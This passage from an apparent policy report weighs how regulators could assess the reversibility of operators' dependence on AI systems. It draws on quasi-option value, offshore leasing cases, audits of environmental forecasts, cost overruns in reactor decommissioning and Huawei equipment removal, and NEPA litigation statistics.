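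Hileman and colleagues suggest that agencies present each project's risks beside those of similar projects. Agencies would keep standard language, which is quick to write and easy to read, but add the comparison that the pipeline documents lacked. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central collection of audits in a standard format, with old versions preserved. The two ideas depend on each other, since a regulator cannot compare a hospital with its peers if their statements are scattered across hundreds of websites or have been overwritten.

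Neither would help much if nobody checked the answers. In New York, the Comptroller's team found many more possible violations than the city did, so the quality of the checking matters. A regulator short of staff could reserve the one-day trial without AI for a few operators chosen at random each year. It could also send back any statement that would still make sense with another hospital's name on the cover.

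## Can irreversibility be given a number?

The Air Force counted the acres of shrub habitat that its training range would destroy, but an official cannot tell from the acreage whether to build now or wait. Since 1974, economists have had a method for that question, which treats the lost chance to learn more and then choose differently as an extra cost of an irreversible decision. The calculation takes a few lines in a textbook example but is much harder for real decisions. In a dispute over offshore oil, an American court let the government leave out most of the calculation.

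### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied a planner who must decide whether to develop a piece of wilderness before knowing how much people will come to value it. The wilderness can't be restored once it is developed, but a planner who waits can still build later if few people turn out to care. An estimate based only on average outcomes ignores this difference, so it overstates the value of development, even for a planner who does not mind taking risks. The missing amount is *quasi-option value*, the benefit that parallel human work gave the electricity company in the earlier example. Claude Henry, a French economist, published a similar result the same year and called it the "irreversibility effect".

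Suppose the hospital group from the earlier example is thinking of adopting its bed-allocation AI permanently. The figures here are invented. If the group adopts the AI now, it gains $10 million this year. Next year there is a 70% chance that the AI works well and yields $60 million, and a 30% chance that it makes serious mistakes and loses $50 million. The group cannot tell yet which will happen, but by next year it will know from other hospitals' experience.

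| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, permanently | 10 + (0.7 × 60) − (0.3 × 50) | 37 |
| Wait a year, then adopt whatever the news | (0.7 × 60) − (0.3 × 50) | 27 |
| Wait a year, then adopt only if the news is good | 0.7 × 60 | 42 |

The third row gives the right value for waiting, because the group should not adopt after bad news. If the group ignored what it would learn, it would compare only the first two rows and adopt now, since waiting would seem only to lose the first year's gain. The quasi-option value is 42 minus 27, or 15, which equals the 30% chance of failure multiplied by the loss of 50 that the group would avoid. The group should give up at most 15 this year in order to wait, and it would give up only 10, so it should wait.

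Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A company that can build a factory whenever it likes holds something like a financial option, which is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. The company uses up its option when it builds. In the hospital example, the right to decide next year is worth 42, so the group should not give it up for a project worth 37. The option value in this sense is only the difference of 5, because it already subtracts the 10 that the group loses by waiting.

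*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) draws a related distinction between quasi-option value and the value of information in the decision as a whole. In the example, the information is worth 5 because it raises the best result the group can expect from 37 to 42. If a regulator asked only for "the option value", one honest operator could answer 15 and another 5, so a dependence statement would have to define the term.

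The example is also simpler than most real choices because the group must adopt everything or nothing. Hanemann found that some of his conclusions need changing when a planner can develop a little at a time. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised but can fail, for example when people strongly prefer steady consumption from year to year.

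### How the reversal cost changes the answer

The example so far assumes that the group cannot remove the AI. Suppose instead that it can remove the AI next year, after the bad news but before the loss, at a reversal cost of *K*. Adopting now is then worth 10 + (0.7 × 60) − 0.3*K*, or 52 − 0.3*K*. Waiting is still worth 42.

| Reversal cost (*K*) | Value of adopting now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
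|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 42 | Adopt |
| 20 | 46 | 42 | Adopt |
| About 33 | 42 | 42 | Equal |
| 40 | 40 | 42 | Wait |
| 50 or more | 37 | 42 | Wait |

The last row stops at 37 because a group facing a reversal cost above 50 would do better to keep the AI and accept the loss. If removal is free, the group has no reason to wait, however uncertain it is about the AI. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* makes the more general point that uncertainty does not affect when a firm should make an investment it can reverse.

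The 60 that the AI yields if it works doesn't affect this choice, because the group collects it either way. The group only has to compare the 10 it gains this year with 0.3*K*, the reversal cost multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. This helps a regulator, because supporters of an AI system can probably exaggerate its long-run benefit more easily than any other figure.

The reversal cost affects the decision, and the operator has a reason to understate it. If the group reports a *K* of 20 when the true figure is 45, adopting now appears to be worth 46 but is really worth 38.5, and the group should have waited. An honest operator can make the same mistake. Suppose removal would cost the group 25 and its patients another 15 in delayed care. A group that counts only its own budget will adopt, although it should wait given the full cost of 40. Estimating *K* for a real system is a separate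 problem.

### The challenge to offshore drilling

The best-documented attempt to make a government calculate the value of waiting is a legal challenge over oil and gas drilling in American coastal waters. Every five years, the Interior Department draws up a programme of lease sales, at which companies bid for the right to drill. The 2012–2017 programme contained 15 possible sales, 12 in the Gulf of Mexico and three off Alaska. The Center for Sustainable Economy, a non-profit organisation, challenged it in the same appeals court that had decided the breeder reactor and *Peterson* cases.

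The centre's lawyer was Michael Livermore, a law professor who had already published the argument. Livermore (2013) contended that officials tend to treat drilling as a now-or-never choice, so they drill too early and do avoidable damage. The oil will still be there in ten years, when drilling may be safer and the government may know more about the harm it does. An advocacy report, *The BP Gulf Coast Oil Spill* (2012), warned that ignoring option value could cost the public hundreds of billions of dollars. It also suggested that better economic models might have helped prevent the 2010 spill. That claim is overstated, because a model showing that risky deep-water drilling should usually wait would not have identified the well that failed.

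Pillard (2015), in *Center for Sustainable Economy v. Jewell*, set out the centre's argument that the department should have put a number on what it would learn by waiting. The centre reasoned that the offshore leasing law requires the department to weigh the advantages of delay, and that earlier decisions required it to put numbers on costs where it could.

Judge Pillard agreed that delay has a "tangible present economic benefit", but the centre had not produced an established method for calculating it in offshore leasing. The centre also conceded that the department had never tried to calculate it and that the petroleum industry had no settled practice of doing so for environmental effects. To do so, the department would have had to forecast progress in drilling, shipping, oceanography and alternative energy, and then value benefits and harms that nobody yet knew about. Pillard quoted Livermore's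 own article on the "substantial amount of data" required. The department had at least considered delay in words, and it had scheduled the sales in two Arctic areas, the Chukchi and Beaufort seas, late in the programme to leave time for research.

The court called its holding narrow. It said an agency may not replace a well-established calculation with a verbal discussion whenever that is convenient, and "had the path been well worn", the department might have had to follow it. Unfortunately, this gives every agency a reason not to be the first to do such a calculation. Livermore later wrote in The Conversation's *Offshore drilling: Why it makes economic sense to wait* that the decision had rejected the now-or-never fallacy. He is right about the reasoning, but the court let the programme stand and did not require the department to calculate anything new.

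### What the department calculated afterwards

The Interior Department's Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) wrote several pages on option value in its next programme, the *2017–2022 Outer Continental Shelf Oil and Gas Leasing Proposed Final Program* (2016). The document defines quasi-option value, cites Arrow and Fisher, and discusses the main uncertainties one by one. It covers most of them only in words, again because they are difficult to quantify and established methods are lacking. BOEM called it "surpassingly difficult" to build a useful model of irreversible environmental damage.

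BOEM did calculate the value of waiting for better oil and gas prices. For each area it worked out a *hurdle price*, the market price below which the area's largest fields are worth more to society if companies explore them under a later programme than if they explore them now. The prices listed below are for a barrel of oil or the equivalent amount of gas, in 2017 dollars.

| Area | Hurdle price | Forecast price for 2017 |
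|---|---|---|
| Beaufort Sea | $35 | $50.00 |
| Chukchi Sea | $33 | $50.00 |
| Cook Inlet, Alaska | $20 | $44.42 |
| Gulf of Mexico, shallow water | $22 | $30.61 |
| Gulf of Mexico, deep water | $34 | $42.92 |

Every area passed, but the test was easy to pass. BOEM based it on very large fields, which are the least likely to gain from delay, and accepted that opening a whole area on that basis might mean leasing some smaller fields too early. It included its best estimates of environmental and social costs, but not the uncertainty around them or the chance of irreversible damage, which had been a large part of the case for waiting. BOEM also noted that the results depend heavily on its assumptions about future prices.

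The hurdle prices did not determine the decision either. The final programme left out the Beaufort and Chukchi seas, which had passed by $15 and $17, and kept the Gulf, which had passed by about $9. This may have been reasonable, because the law lists many other factors and the test covered only prices. BOEM itself described the hurdle price as a guide to one part of option value. Still, a dependence statement with a precise figure for the one thing the operator can calculate could mislead a reader who takes that figure as a full measure of how hard the dependency would be to reverse.

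Since then the government has had less freedom to wait. BOEM's *2024–2029 National Outer Continental Shelf Oil and Gas Leasing Proposed Final Program* (2023) scheduled only three sales, all in the Gulf, and left the interior secretary free to delay or cancel them. In July 2025 Congress ordered at least 30 more Gulf sales by 2040, including at least two in every year from 2026 to 2039, which leaves officials little use for an estimate of what waiting on those sales is worth. Childs (2025) described the new law in *Healthy Gulf v. United States Department of the Interior*, a decision that upheld the three-sale programme. In November 2025 the department began replacing that programme, and BOEM's *11th National Oil and Gas Leasing Program Development* lists a first proposal for 34 sales on top of those Congress had required.

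Elsewhere, official advice to consider the value of waiting is easier to find than official calculations of it. In 2003 the White House budget office told agencies, in its Circular A-4 on analysing regulations, that they could count the benefit of delaying a decision as a cost of acting at once. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) covers the method in its handbook on environmental cost-benefit analysis. Even the economists who developed the theory have had trouble finding real data. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) shows how an analyst might measure the value of waiting, but its example is partly realistic and partly hypothetical.

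### If the probabilities are guesses

The hospital group has no good way of knowing that its chance of failure is 30% (the next section covers how accurate such forecasts have been), but it can calculate how likely failure would have to be for waiting to make sense. Waiting is better when the chance of failure multiplied by the reversal cost is greater than the 10 the group would gain this year. The break-even chance is 25% if the reversal cost is 40, and 50% if it is 20. If the chance of failure is below 20%, waiting is never better, because the group cannot lose more than 50.

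A manager who cannot choose between 30% and 35% may still be sure that the chance is well above 20%. The regulator, or a rival hospital that has used the same software, can then dispute that claim without agreeing on an exact probability. BOEM's hurdle price is a break-even figure of the same kind, and an economic study similarly calculated how high the oil price would have to be to justify drilling in Alaska's Arctic National Wildlife Refuge. A break-even figure is less helpful when the plausible range runs from 10% to 40%, which may be common with new AI systems. The calculation then cannot settle the choice, but it does show which figure is worth investigating.

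### If learning comes only from use

In the example, the hospital group learns from other hospitals while it waits, but it might learn some things only by using the AI itself. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. If the group learned nothing by waiting a year, waiting would be worth 27 instead of 42, and adopting now would be better at any reversal cost.

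BOEM used this point to explain why waiting might not help with its largest uncertainty, the amount of oil. In 1983 companies paid $633 million for leases in the Navarin Basin off Alaska, which the government thought might hold 1.3 billion barrels. The companies drilled eight exploration wells and found no oil or gas, and the government later cut its estimate to 0.13 billion barrels. Surveys from ships could have reduced the uncertainty, but only drilling could show whether the oil was there.

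Fisher and Hanemann (1985) considered this problem in *Quasi-Option Value*, replying to another economist. BOEM quotes their conclusion that this kind of learning "strengthens the case for *some* development". Fisher and Hanemann then ask whether development is the only way to learn, and how much of it is necessary. For environmental harm, the answers often favour waiting. BOEM has spent more than $1 billion over 40 years on research into subjects such as ocean currents and protected species, and it accepts that this knowledge largely does not depend on drilling.

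An AI operator can often learn from a small trial. Suppose the hospital group uses the AI in a tenth of its wards this year, gains 1, and can remove it for a tenth of the full reversal cost *K*. If the trial reveals whether the AI works, the group can expect 43 − 0.03*K*. When *K* is 40, that is 41.8, compared with 40 for adopting everywhere at once. The trial is better when *K* is above about 33, the same threshold as before, so the reversal cost is still worth knowing even when waiting alone would teach the group nothing.

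A trial run while all the coordinators are still employed can show how well the AI assigns beds, but not how the hospital would cope without the AI once most of them have left. If every hospital waits for the others to adopt the AI first, there will be no results to learn from. A regulator might want a few well-staffed hospitals to adopt early and share what they find.

### What delay costs

Waiting also means going without what the project would provide. Pillard noted that each day of delay leaves fuel in the ground that people could use. Quasi-option value takes this loss into account, but the result is reliable only if the analyst has counted the loss properly. If the hospital's AI gained 16 in its first year instead of 10, adopting now would be worth at least 43 and the group should not wait, even if it could never remove the AI. An AI that gets emergency patients treated sooner could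 easily reach that figure if the group values their health as well as its own savings.

Delay can do harm too. When the Interior Department compared drilling with not drilling, it assumed that Americans would get most of the missing energy from other oil and gas. That would mean more wells on land, closer to where people live, and more tankers carrying imported oil near the coast. For each area it considered, the department concluded that the substitutes would do at least as much environmental and social damage as drilling there. The centre objected to how the department divided these costs between areas, and argued that a fairer method would favour leaving Alaska alone. The court found the department's method debatable but lawful. A hospital making the same kind of comparison would count both the mistakes that tired coordinators make with the old program and those the AI might make.

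Postponing a decision may also upset other people's plans. BOEM argues that a predictable schedule of lease sales makes leases more valuable, because companies can plan their spending. This is a fair point, but an agency could use it against almost any delay, and it would be more convincing with a figure.

### Irreversibility on both sides

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar who ran the White House office that reviews regulations from 2009 to 2012, takes the objection further. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, a 2006 article, he accepts that it can be worth paying to keep options open, but argues that precautions are often irreversible too. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, but the money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered either. A rule against irreversible choices would therefore not settle which option to take.

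Sunstein's argument applies to AI. A patient's death is an irreversible loss whether the old program or the AI missed the emergency. The hospital might also lose options by waiting, for instance if its best coordinators retire before they can help test the AI. The sensible response is to estimate what each choice would close off, so a dependence statement should describe the losses from not adopting the AI as well as the cost of removing it.

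BOEM found a version of this problem in its own procedure. While preparing a five-year programme, it can remove an area at any stage but cannot put one back. Dropping an area early therefore gives up an option, whereas including it does not commit the government to a sale, because the secretary can still cancel it. BOEM points out that the department kept the Beaufort and Chukchi seas in the 2012–2017 programme and then cancelled both sales when oil prices and companies' interest were low. The argument is sound on these facts, though it is also convenient for an agency that wants to keep areas open to drilling.

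An operator that keeps people doing the work alongside the AI keeps both choices open in much the same way, provided it can also cancel the AI contract. Adopting and postponing are also seldom equally irreversible. If a hospital postpones its AI system for a year, it loses that year's benefits, including any lives the AI would have saved, but it can normally still adopt the system later. If it adopts the system and dismisses its coordinators, it may be unable to get them back.

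## How accurate have advance estimates of impacts and removal costs been?

The hospital group's choice between adopting its AI and waiting depended on forecasts of how likely the AI was to fail and how much it would cost to remove. Since the 1980s, a few researchers have checked the forecasts in old environmental statements against what happened. Governments have also had to revise the estimates they published for some very expensive removals, of nuclear plants and of Chinese telephone equipment. Many of the environmental forecasts were too vague to prove wrong. Several of the removal estimates roughly doubled, and one rose even more.

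### What 29 American statements predicted

Culhane, Friesema and Beecher carried out the best-known American audit, *Forecasts and environmental decisionmaking* (1987). They randomly selected 150 environmental impact statements filed between 1974 and 1978, then chose 29 for fieldwork, most of them for projects old enough to have several years of data. The projects included dams, highways, nuclear facilities and housing estates.

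The 29 statements contained 1,105 forecasts. Culhane, summarizing the work in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987), reports that fewer than a quarter of the forecasts gave a number and only one gave a numerical probability. The team had planned to compare conditions before and after each project statistically, but neither the forecasts nor the records were good enough, so they judged 239 forecasts one at a time.

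| Verdict | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|
| Close to what happened | 65 |
| Within the range of a vague forecast | 64 |
| Right direction, but the effect was smaller than forecast | 25 |
| Right direction, but the effect was larger than forecast | 10 |
| Forecast an effect, but the data show none clearly | 18 |
| Inconsistent with what happened | 15 |
| Other verdicts, such as disputed or complicated cases | 42 |

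The statement for a housing project in St. Paul, Minnesota, said local schools had "sufficient capacity" for the new children. This forecast was so vague that it would have been correct if enrolment had fallen and nearly correct if it had doubled. Culhane defends it as sensible because officials needed to know whether the schools would cope, not how many children would enrol. But readers could not judge the forecaster's skill from it.

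Culhane deliberately called the forecasts "not inaccurate" rather than accurate, because few were plainly wrong but only about a third were tolerably accurate. The statements were better at listing effects than at estimating their size. Interviews with people who knew the projects identified only three effects that the statements had missed entirely, although the statements had badly understated another five. EIANZ's *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, a note from the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, describes the same pattern in later studies, where assessors rarely overlook an impact but often get its size wrong.

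The Army Corps of Engineers made two forecasts about deepening a shipping channel near Boston, and only the one about its own blasting was largely accurate. It promised that the blasting would not shake the nearest building on shore by more than 0.5 inches per second. A consultant it hired measured every blast, and over 36 days of blasting only one reading exceeded the limit, at 0.53. The Corps also forecast that the deeper channel would let larger tankers use the harbour, which was the main economic case for the work. The number of large tankers instead fell from between 30 and 50 a year to between 15 and 25, because the power station that had been receiving them closed at about the same time, and the Corps had no control over the electricity company's choice of fuel.

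### The same record can look good or bad

British statements seem to have done much better. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, used site visits, interviews and documents to try to check 865 predictions from 28 projects. They could test 488 of them, and judged 79% of those accurate or nearly accurate. Counting the 377 they could not test, they confirmed only 44% of all the predictions.

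Ralf Buckley's 1991 Australian audit is often cited as evidence of failed predictions. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments* reports that he reviewed 181 impact statements and found the predictions less than 50% accurate. That percentage measures how close the predictions were to the actual results, not how many were right. Buckley scored each numerical prediction by the ratio between the predicted and actual figures, so predicting 10 tonnes of pollution when 20 followed would score 50%, as would predicting 20 when 10 followed. The average score was 44%. Predictions averaged 33% when the damage was greater than expected and 53% otherwise.

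Culhane's team found more overestimates than underestimates, so forecasters do not always play down effects. They seem to do so most when approval depends on the forecast. In the American audit, economic forecasts scored lowest of the four main types, and controversial forecasts scored lower still. But the gap for economic forecasts was small, and controversial effects may be harder to judge afterwards.

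### Jobs, taxes and clean water

Mining is a harsher test, because a mine's promised jobs and taxes are often the reason for accepting its damage. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts with results for three coal mines in British Columbia. According to Tumbler RidgeLines' *Environmental Impact Assessments not living up to promise, says study* (2023), between 1999 and 2019 the mines provided 7,260 of the 12,245 person-years of work forecast (59%) and paid $86 million of the $250 million forecast in corporate tax (34%).

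The mines' current owner, Conuma, objected that earlier companies had made most of these forecasts and that the study ended just as business was improving. Its chief executive said that by 2023 the mines and supporting businesses employed about 1,100 people, and that the company had paid about $100 million in tax the year before. This is a fair defence of Conuma but a weaker one of the forecasts, which were for particular years. An official weighing those jobs against harm to caribou had no way of knowing that many would arrive two decades late.

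A wider audit, *Does regulation delay mines?* (2024), covers 27 mines that British Columbia had approved. Thirteen never operated, and only seven opened on time. Where the researchers had enough data, employment was on average 82% below forecast and production 77% below. These averages probably exaggerate the typical shortfall, because many operating mines published too little data to be included, while mines that never opened could be counted as zeros. The evidence on the reasons for delay is stronger. Companies usually blamed prices or finance, and cited regulation in only three of 20 cases.

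Predictions about water quality at American metal mines were wrong in a similar way. *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines* (Kuipers, Maest and colleagues, 2006) compared environmental impact statements with later water records. Maest and Kuipers (2007) report in *Importance of Improved Geology and Geochemistry to Improving the Environmental Impact Statement* that, of the 25 mines they studied in detail, 76% broke water quality standards because of mining. According to a summary by Earthworks, a group that campaigns against damage from mining, all the mines had predicted that they would comply. Earthworks also funded the study, and the researchers selected the 25 mines, so the percentage may not hold for the whole industry.

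According to the summary, measures meant to protect the water also failed at 64% of the mines. Culhane's team, by contrast, found that agencies generally carried out the mitigation they had promised. The findings may differ because Culhane's team mostly checked whether an agency had carried out a measure, while the mine auditors checked whether it worked. Similarly, an operator could keep all eight coordinators it promised to keep and still find that they can't run the emergency queue.

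### Why hardly anyone checks

Once officials have approved a project, no decision depends on whether the forecast was right. The developer would have to pay for a check that could only embarrass it. The agency has other applications to review, and NEPA does not require it to monitor results. *Accountability and Transparency in British Columbia's Mining Sector* (Al Bouchi, Collard and Dempsey, 2025) found that no government body in the province systematically checks whether mines deliver their forecast benefits.

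Outsiders who try to check these estimates soon find that records are missing. Kuipers and Maest found that no single archive held all the environmental statements, and that some states kept their water data only in disorganised piles of paper. The coal mine audit was possible largely because public companies had owned the mines for years and had to publish their accounts. Conuma is private, so repeating the study would be harder. Vague predictions are hard to check even when the data are good. *Predicted and observed impacts of COVID-19 lockdowns*, a check of two British health impact assessments, compared only the direction of each effect, because the assessments had mostly described severity in words.

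Some laws require follow-up after an assessment. Canada's 1992 assessment act provided for follow-up programmes, which should verify predictions and measure whether mitigation works, according to Storey's *Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EA*. A legal requirement does not always ensure good follow-up. *Biodiversity Monitoring in Impact Assessment Follow-up*, a study of a mine in the Brazilian Amazon, notes that regulators may lack the resources to do it well and that incomplete rules can lead to inconsistent demands.

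Monitoring can help agencies adjust projects and improve later forecasts, as well as check the original ones. The Corps would have known at once from the blasting measurements near Boston if it had needed smaller charges. At a dam in Ohio, the Corps measured temperature and oxygen at several depths each month, which allowed Culhane's team to confirm one of the most technical forecasts in their sample. Most participants in the Council on Environmental Quality's 1997 review wanted agencies to monitor real effects. They argued that an agency able to adjust a project later could start sooner and spend less, because it would not have to answer every question first. Several agencies were already using their monitoring results to improve forecasts for similar projects.

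For AI, this argument holds only while the operator can still adjust. The participants themselves limited it to cases where permanent damage was unlikely. Monitoring a hospital's fallback capacity is useful while the coordinators still work there, but after they leave it mostly shows that the capacity has been lost.

### Taking apart a reactor

The audits discussed so far cover the effects of building something. Estimates of the cost of removing it are closer to what a dependence statement would need. Nuclear power has the longest record of such estimates because operators must plan to dismantle their reactors and set aside money for the work.

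The Connecticut Yankee plant closed in 1996. In 2000 its owner, a company belonging to several New England utilities, estimated the remaining cost of decommissioning at about $435 million. In 2003 it raised the figure to about $830 million. Electricity customers were paying for the work through their bills, so a low estimate postponed part of the charge. But some of the increase came from events outside the plant. The federal government had failed to collect the used fuel as promised, so the company had to plan for years of storage, and security became more expensive after the attacks of September 2001. The company also found more contamination than it had expected and dismissed its main contractor partway through. The demolition ended in 2007, but the fuel is still stored at the site, so the total cost is still unknown.

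The National Audit Office, which checks government spending in Britain, reported in 2022 that the estimated cost of decommissioning the country's advanced gas-cooled reactors had risen from £12.6 billion in 2004–05 to £23.5 billion, after adjusting for inflation. EDF, which runs the stations, prepares the estimates, but a taxpayer-backed fund pays for the work, so EDF had less reason than most operators to keep the figure low. Nobody had yet dismantled a commercial reactor of this type, so lack of experience may explain more of the increase than self-interest does.

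Cleaning up Sellafield, where Britain made plutonium for its first nuclear weapons, should take until about 2125. In 2024 the National Audit Office put the cost at £136 billion, almost 19% more in real terms than five years earlier. The estimate comes from the state-owned company that runs the site, which depends on the government for its budget. The hardest part of the cleanup is a set of ponds and silos that workers filled with waste from the 1950s onwards without planning how to empty them. They also kept poor records, so engineers have to find out what the waste is before they can estimate the cost of removing it.

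AI operators could create the same problem much faster. An organization that lets staff build their own automated workflows, as the Pentagon did with Claude, may later have no list of what it needs to replace.

### Replacing Huawei and ZTE

In 2012 a congressional committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American telephone networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. In 2020 Congress passed a law to have it removed, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked carriers what replacement would cost. Their estimates totaled about $1.84 billion. That December, Congress provided $1.9 billion, which appeared to be enough.

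When carriers applied for reimbursement in early 2022, they asked for about $5.6 billion. The FCC cut this to $4.98 billion, still 2.7 times the 2020 survey estimate. Part of the increase came from carriers the survey had left out and larger ones that Congress had since made eligible. Equipment and labour prices had also risen. Carriers also had little reason to pay engineers to inspect every tower for the survey, but when they applied for reimbursement, they would have to pay for anything they left out.

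The low first estimate then slowed the removal. The FCC could pay only about 40% of each approved claim, and many small carriers could not afford to go ahead without the rest. Congress did not authorise the missing $3.08 billion until December 2024. In September 2026, almost six years after the first appropriation, *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the FCC had recently given participants more time.

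| What had to go | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut Yankee reactor | $435 million (2000) | $830 million (2003) | About 90% |
| Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors | £12.6 billion (2004–05) | £23.5 billion (2021) | About 85%, after inflation |
| Sellafield | About £115 billion (2019) | £136 billion (2024) | 19%, after inflation |
| Huawei and ZTE equipment | $1.84 billion (2020) | $4.98 billion (2022) | About 170% |

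These four cases cannot show how inaccurate a typical removal estimate is, because none of the later figures is a final cost and prominent cases tend to be the troubled ones. However, all four estimates were wrong in the same direction, unlike the environmental forecasts in Culhane's sample.

It can also be difficult to prove that equipment is gone. Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear* describes a provider that could not confirm it had properly destroyed its old equipment and agreed to pay $11,000. More broadly, DiMolfetta (2026), in *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks*, reported that some Chinese companies had kept footholds in American networks despite years of federal action to keep them out.

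### A forecast about Chinese AI models

On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chair two US House committees, applied the Huawei example to AI in a report on Chinese *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. They warned that when a foreign technology becomes deeply embedded, removing it "takes years and costs American taxpayers billions of dollars" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the coding tool Cursor among users of these models.

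This forecast is untested because nobody has ordered the removal. It would also be hard to score, since "years" could mean two or ten. The chairmen want American companies to stop adopting the models, which gives them a reason to make removing them later sound difficult. In the subtitle of its *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House Select Committee on China accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted".

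The comparison with Huawei is weak in one respect, because carriers had to send crews up towers to replace radios, whereas a company can install another model without site visits. The Pentagon took a little over seven months to replace Claude. But open-weight models may be harder to remove than radios. The report finds that much of their use is hard to track. A supplier such as Anthropic knows its customers and can cut them off, but a downloaded copy keeps working whatever its maker does, perhaps inside a product whose buyers don't know it is there. A government would have to find these copies before it could estimate the impact or cost of removing them.

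### Which estimates to trust

Forecasts were most accurate for near-term effects that the forecaster controlled and could measure, such as the shaking from a blast. They were least accurate when they depended on what other people later decided, which could affect the price of coal, whether a power station closed or whether the government collected used fuel as promised. These forecasts got worse the further ahead they reached, because more people had time to change their minds.

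Physical forecasts have not always been more accurate than organisational ones. In Culhane's audit, forecasts of social effects scored slightly higher than physical ones, although almost a third of the social forecasts passed because they were vague. Forecasters got physical conditions wrong at the mines and at Sellafield because they had not found out enough about the rock or the silos. Some organisational facts are easy to establish. For example, a hospital can count its trained staff within a day.

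Experience with a type of project improved forecasts less than one might hope. First attempts, such as dismantling a new type of reactor, went badly, but companies had been digging metal mines for generations and still predicted clean water that they did not deliver. Kuipers and Maest knew of no earlier systematic comparison of such predictions with results, and people who repeat a forecast without learning how the last one turned out have no particular reason to improve.

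The AI model an operator describes may be obsolete within months. An estimate of what it will cost to leave that model in five years would therefore depend on products that don't exist yet, as the Pentagon's forecasts partly did. A dependence statement would be more reliable if the operator forecast only the next six months or so and revised the statement whenever the model changed.

Frequent model changes do make forecasts easier to check. A reactor owner may dismantle one plant in a lifetime, but a hospital that changes models twice a year can compare two forecasts a year with the actual time and cost. Within a few years, a regulator could use that record to correct the hospital's next estimate. However, the record would cover only switches from one model to another, and it might make managers more confident about returning to work without AI, which they had never tried.

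Until such records exist, a regulator could at least test whether a decision would still be right if the cost estimate were as wrong as those in earlier removals. In the hospital example, waiting is the better choice if reversal would cost more than about $33 million. If the group estimated $20 million, and that was too low by the same factor as the carriers' first estimate for removing Huawei and ZTE equipment, the true cost would be $54 million and adopting now would be a mistake.

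## How much litigation do required statements bring, and what does it achieve?

If a hospital group reports a reversal cost of $20 million when the true figure is $54 million, someone has to be able to object. In the United States, most serious objections to weak environmental statements come from private groups suing in federal court. They challenge a tiny share of all environmental reviews but roughly a quarter of those for large energy and transport projects, and they usually lose.

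### How a paperwork duty became enforceable

NEPA does not mention courts. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) reports that nobody in the congressional debates suggested that judges might review the statements.

Judges took on that job in 1971, in a case named after the Calvert Cliffs nuclear power station in Maryland. The Atomic Energy Commission's rules required staff to put an environmental statement in each licensing file, but the boards that granted licences could ignore it unless somebody objected. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the rules, saying that Congress "did not intend the Act to be a paper tiger". By March 1973, opponents of federal projects had filed 363 lawsuits under NEPA, and judges had issued 51 injunctions, or orders to stop work.

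Plaintiffs sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge a federal agency's final decisions. The judge cannot reject a project for being harmful, but can rule on whether the agency took a "hard look" at the environmental effects. To decide that, the judge reads the agency's own file to see whether the agency considered the important effects and reasonable alternatives, relied on evidence and explained its conclusions.

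A plaintiff must also have *standing*, meaning a personal stake in the outcome. In the coal case that later reached the Supreme Court as *Kleppe*, the appeals court let the Sierra Club sue because some of its members lived near a proposed mine. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court remarked that someone living beside the site of a planned dam could sue over a missing statement without showing that a proper one would stop the dam, which few plaintiffs could show.

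A plaintiff who wins gets a court order, not damages. The judge can send the statement back for more work (a *remand*), cancel the project's approval in the meantime (*vacatur*) or issue an injunction. In 1971 a judge halted construction of the Gillham Dam in Arkansas because the Army Corps of Engineers had not properly studied the alternatives. The Corps wrote a fuller statement, the judge lifted the injunction the next year, and the Corps finished the dam. Some courts granted injunctions almost automatically after a NEPA violation until the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that plaintiffs must meet the same test as in other cases.

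### Counting the lawsuits

The main official figures come from the Council on Environmental Quality's *NEPA Litigation Surveys*, in which the Council asked agencies from 2001 to 2013 how many NEPA lawsuits they faced and how the cases ended. Agencies reported an average of about 115 new lawsuits a year. For 2001, they reported 66 judgments in their favour, 18 remands and nine permanent injunctions. The surveys did not cover how long cases took.

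Ruple and Race (2020), in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, used these surveys to estimate that opponents challenge one NEPA decision in 450. *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024) covers appeals. It was published by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants to limit such lawsuits. Bennon and Wilson instead started with large projects and searched legal databases for lawsuits against each one. NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, also counts appeals.

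| Study | Sample | Share taken to court | Government's success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruple and Race | 1,499 lawsuits filed in 2001–2013 | About 0.2% of all reviews; 16% of final EISs led to a ruling on their adequacy | Won 63%, lost 19%, neutral result in 18% | Median of 23 months per case, taken from another study |
| Breakthrough Institute | 387 appeals in 2013–2022 | Not estimated | Won about 80% | Average of 4.2 years from publishing the review to the end of the appeal |
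| NAEP | 388 appeals in 2006–2022 | Not estimated | Won 78% | Not given |
| Bennon and Wilson | 355 energy and transport projects with an EIS finished in 2010–2018 | 28%, or 25% counting only NEPA claims | Not given | Not given |

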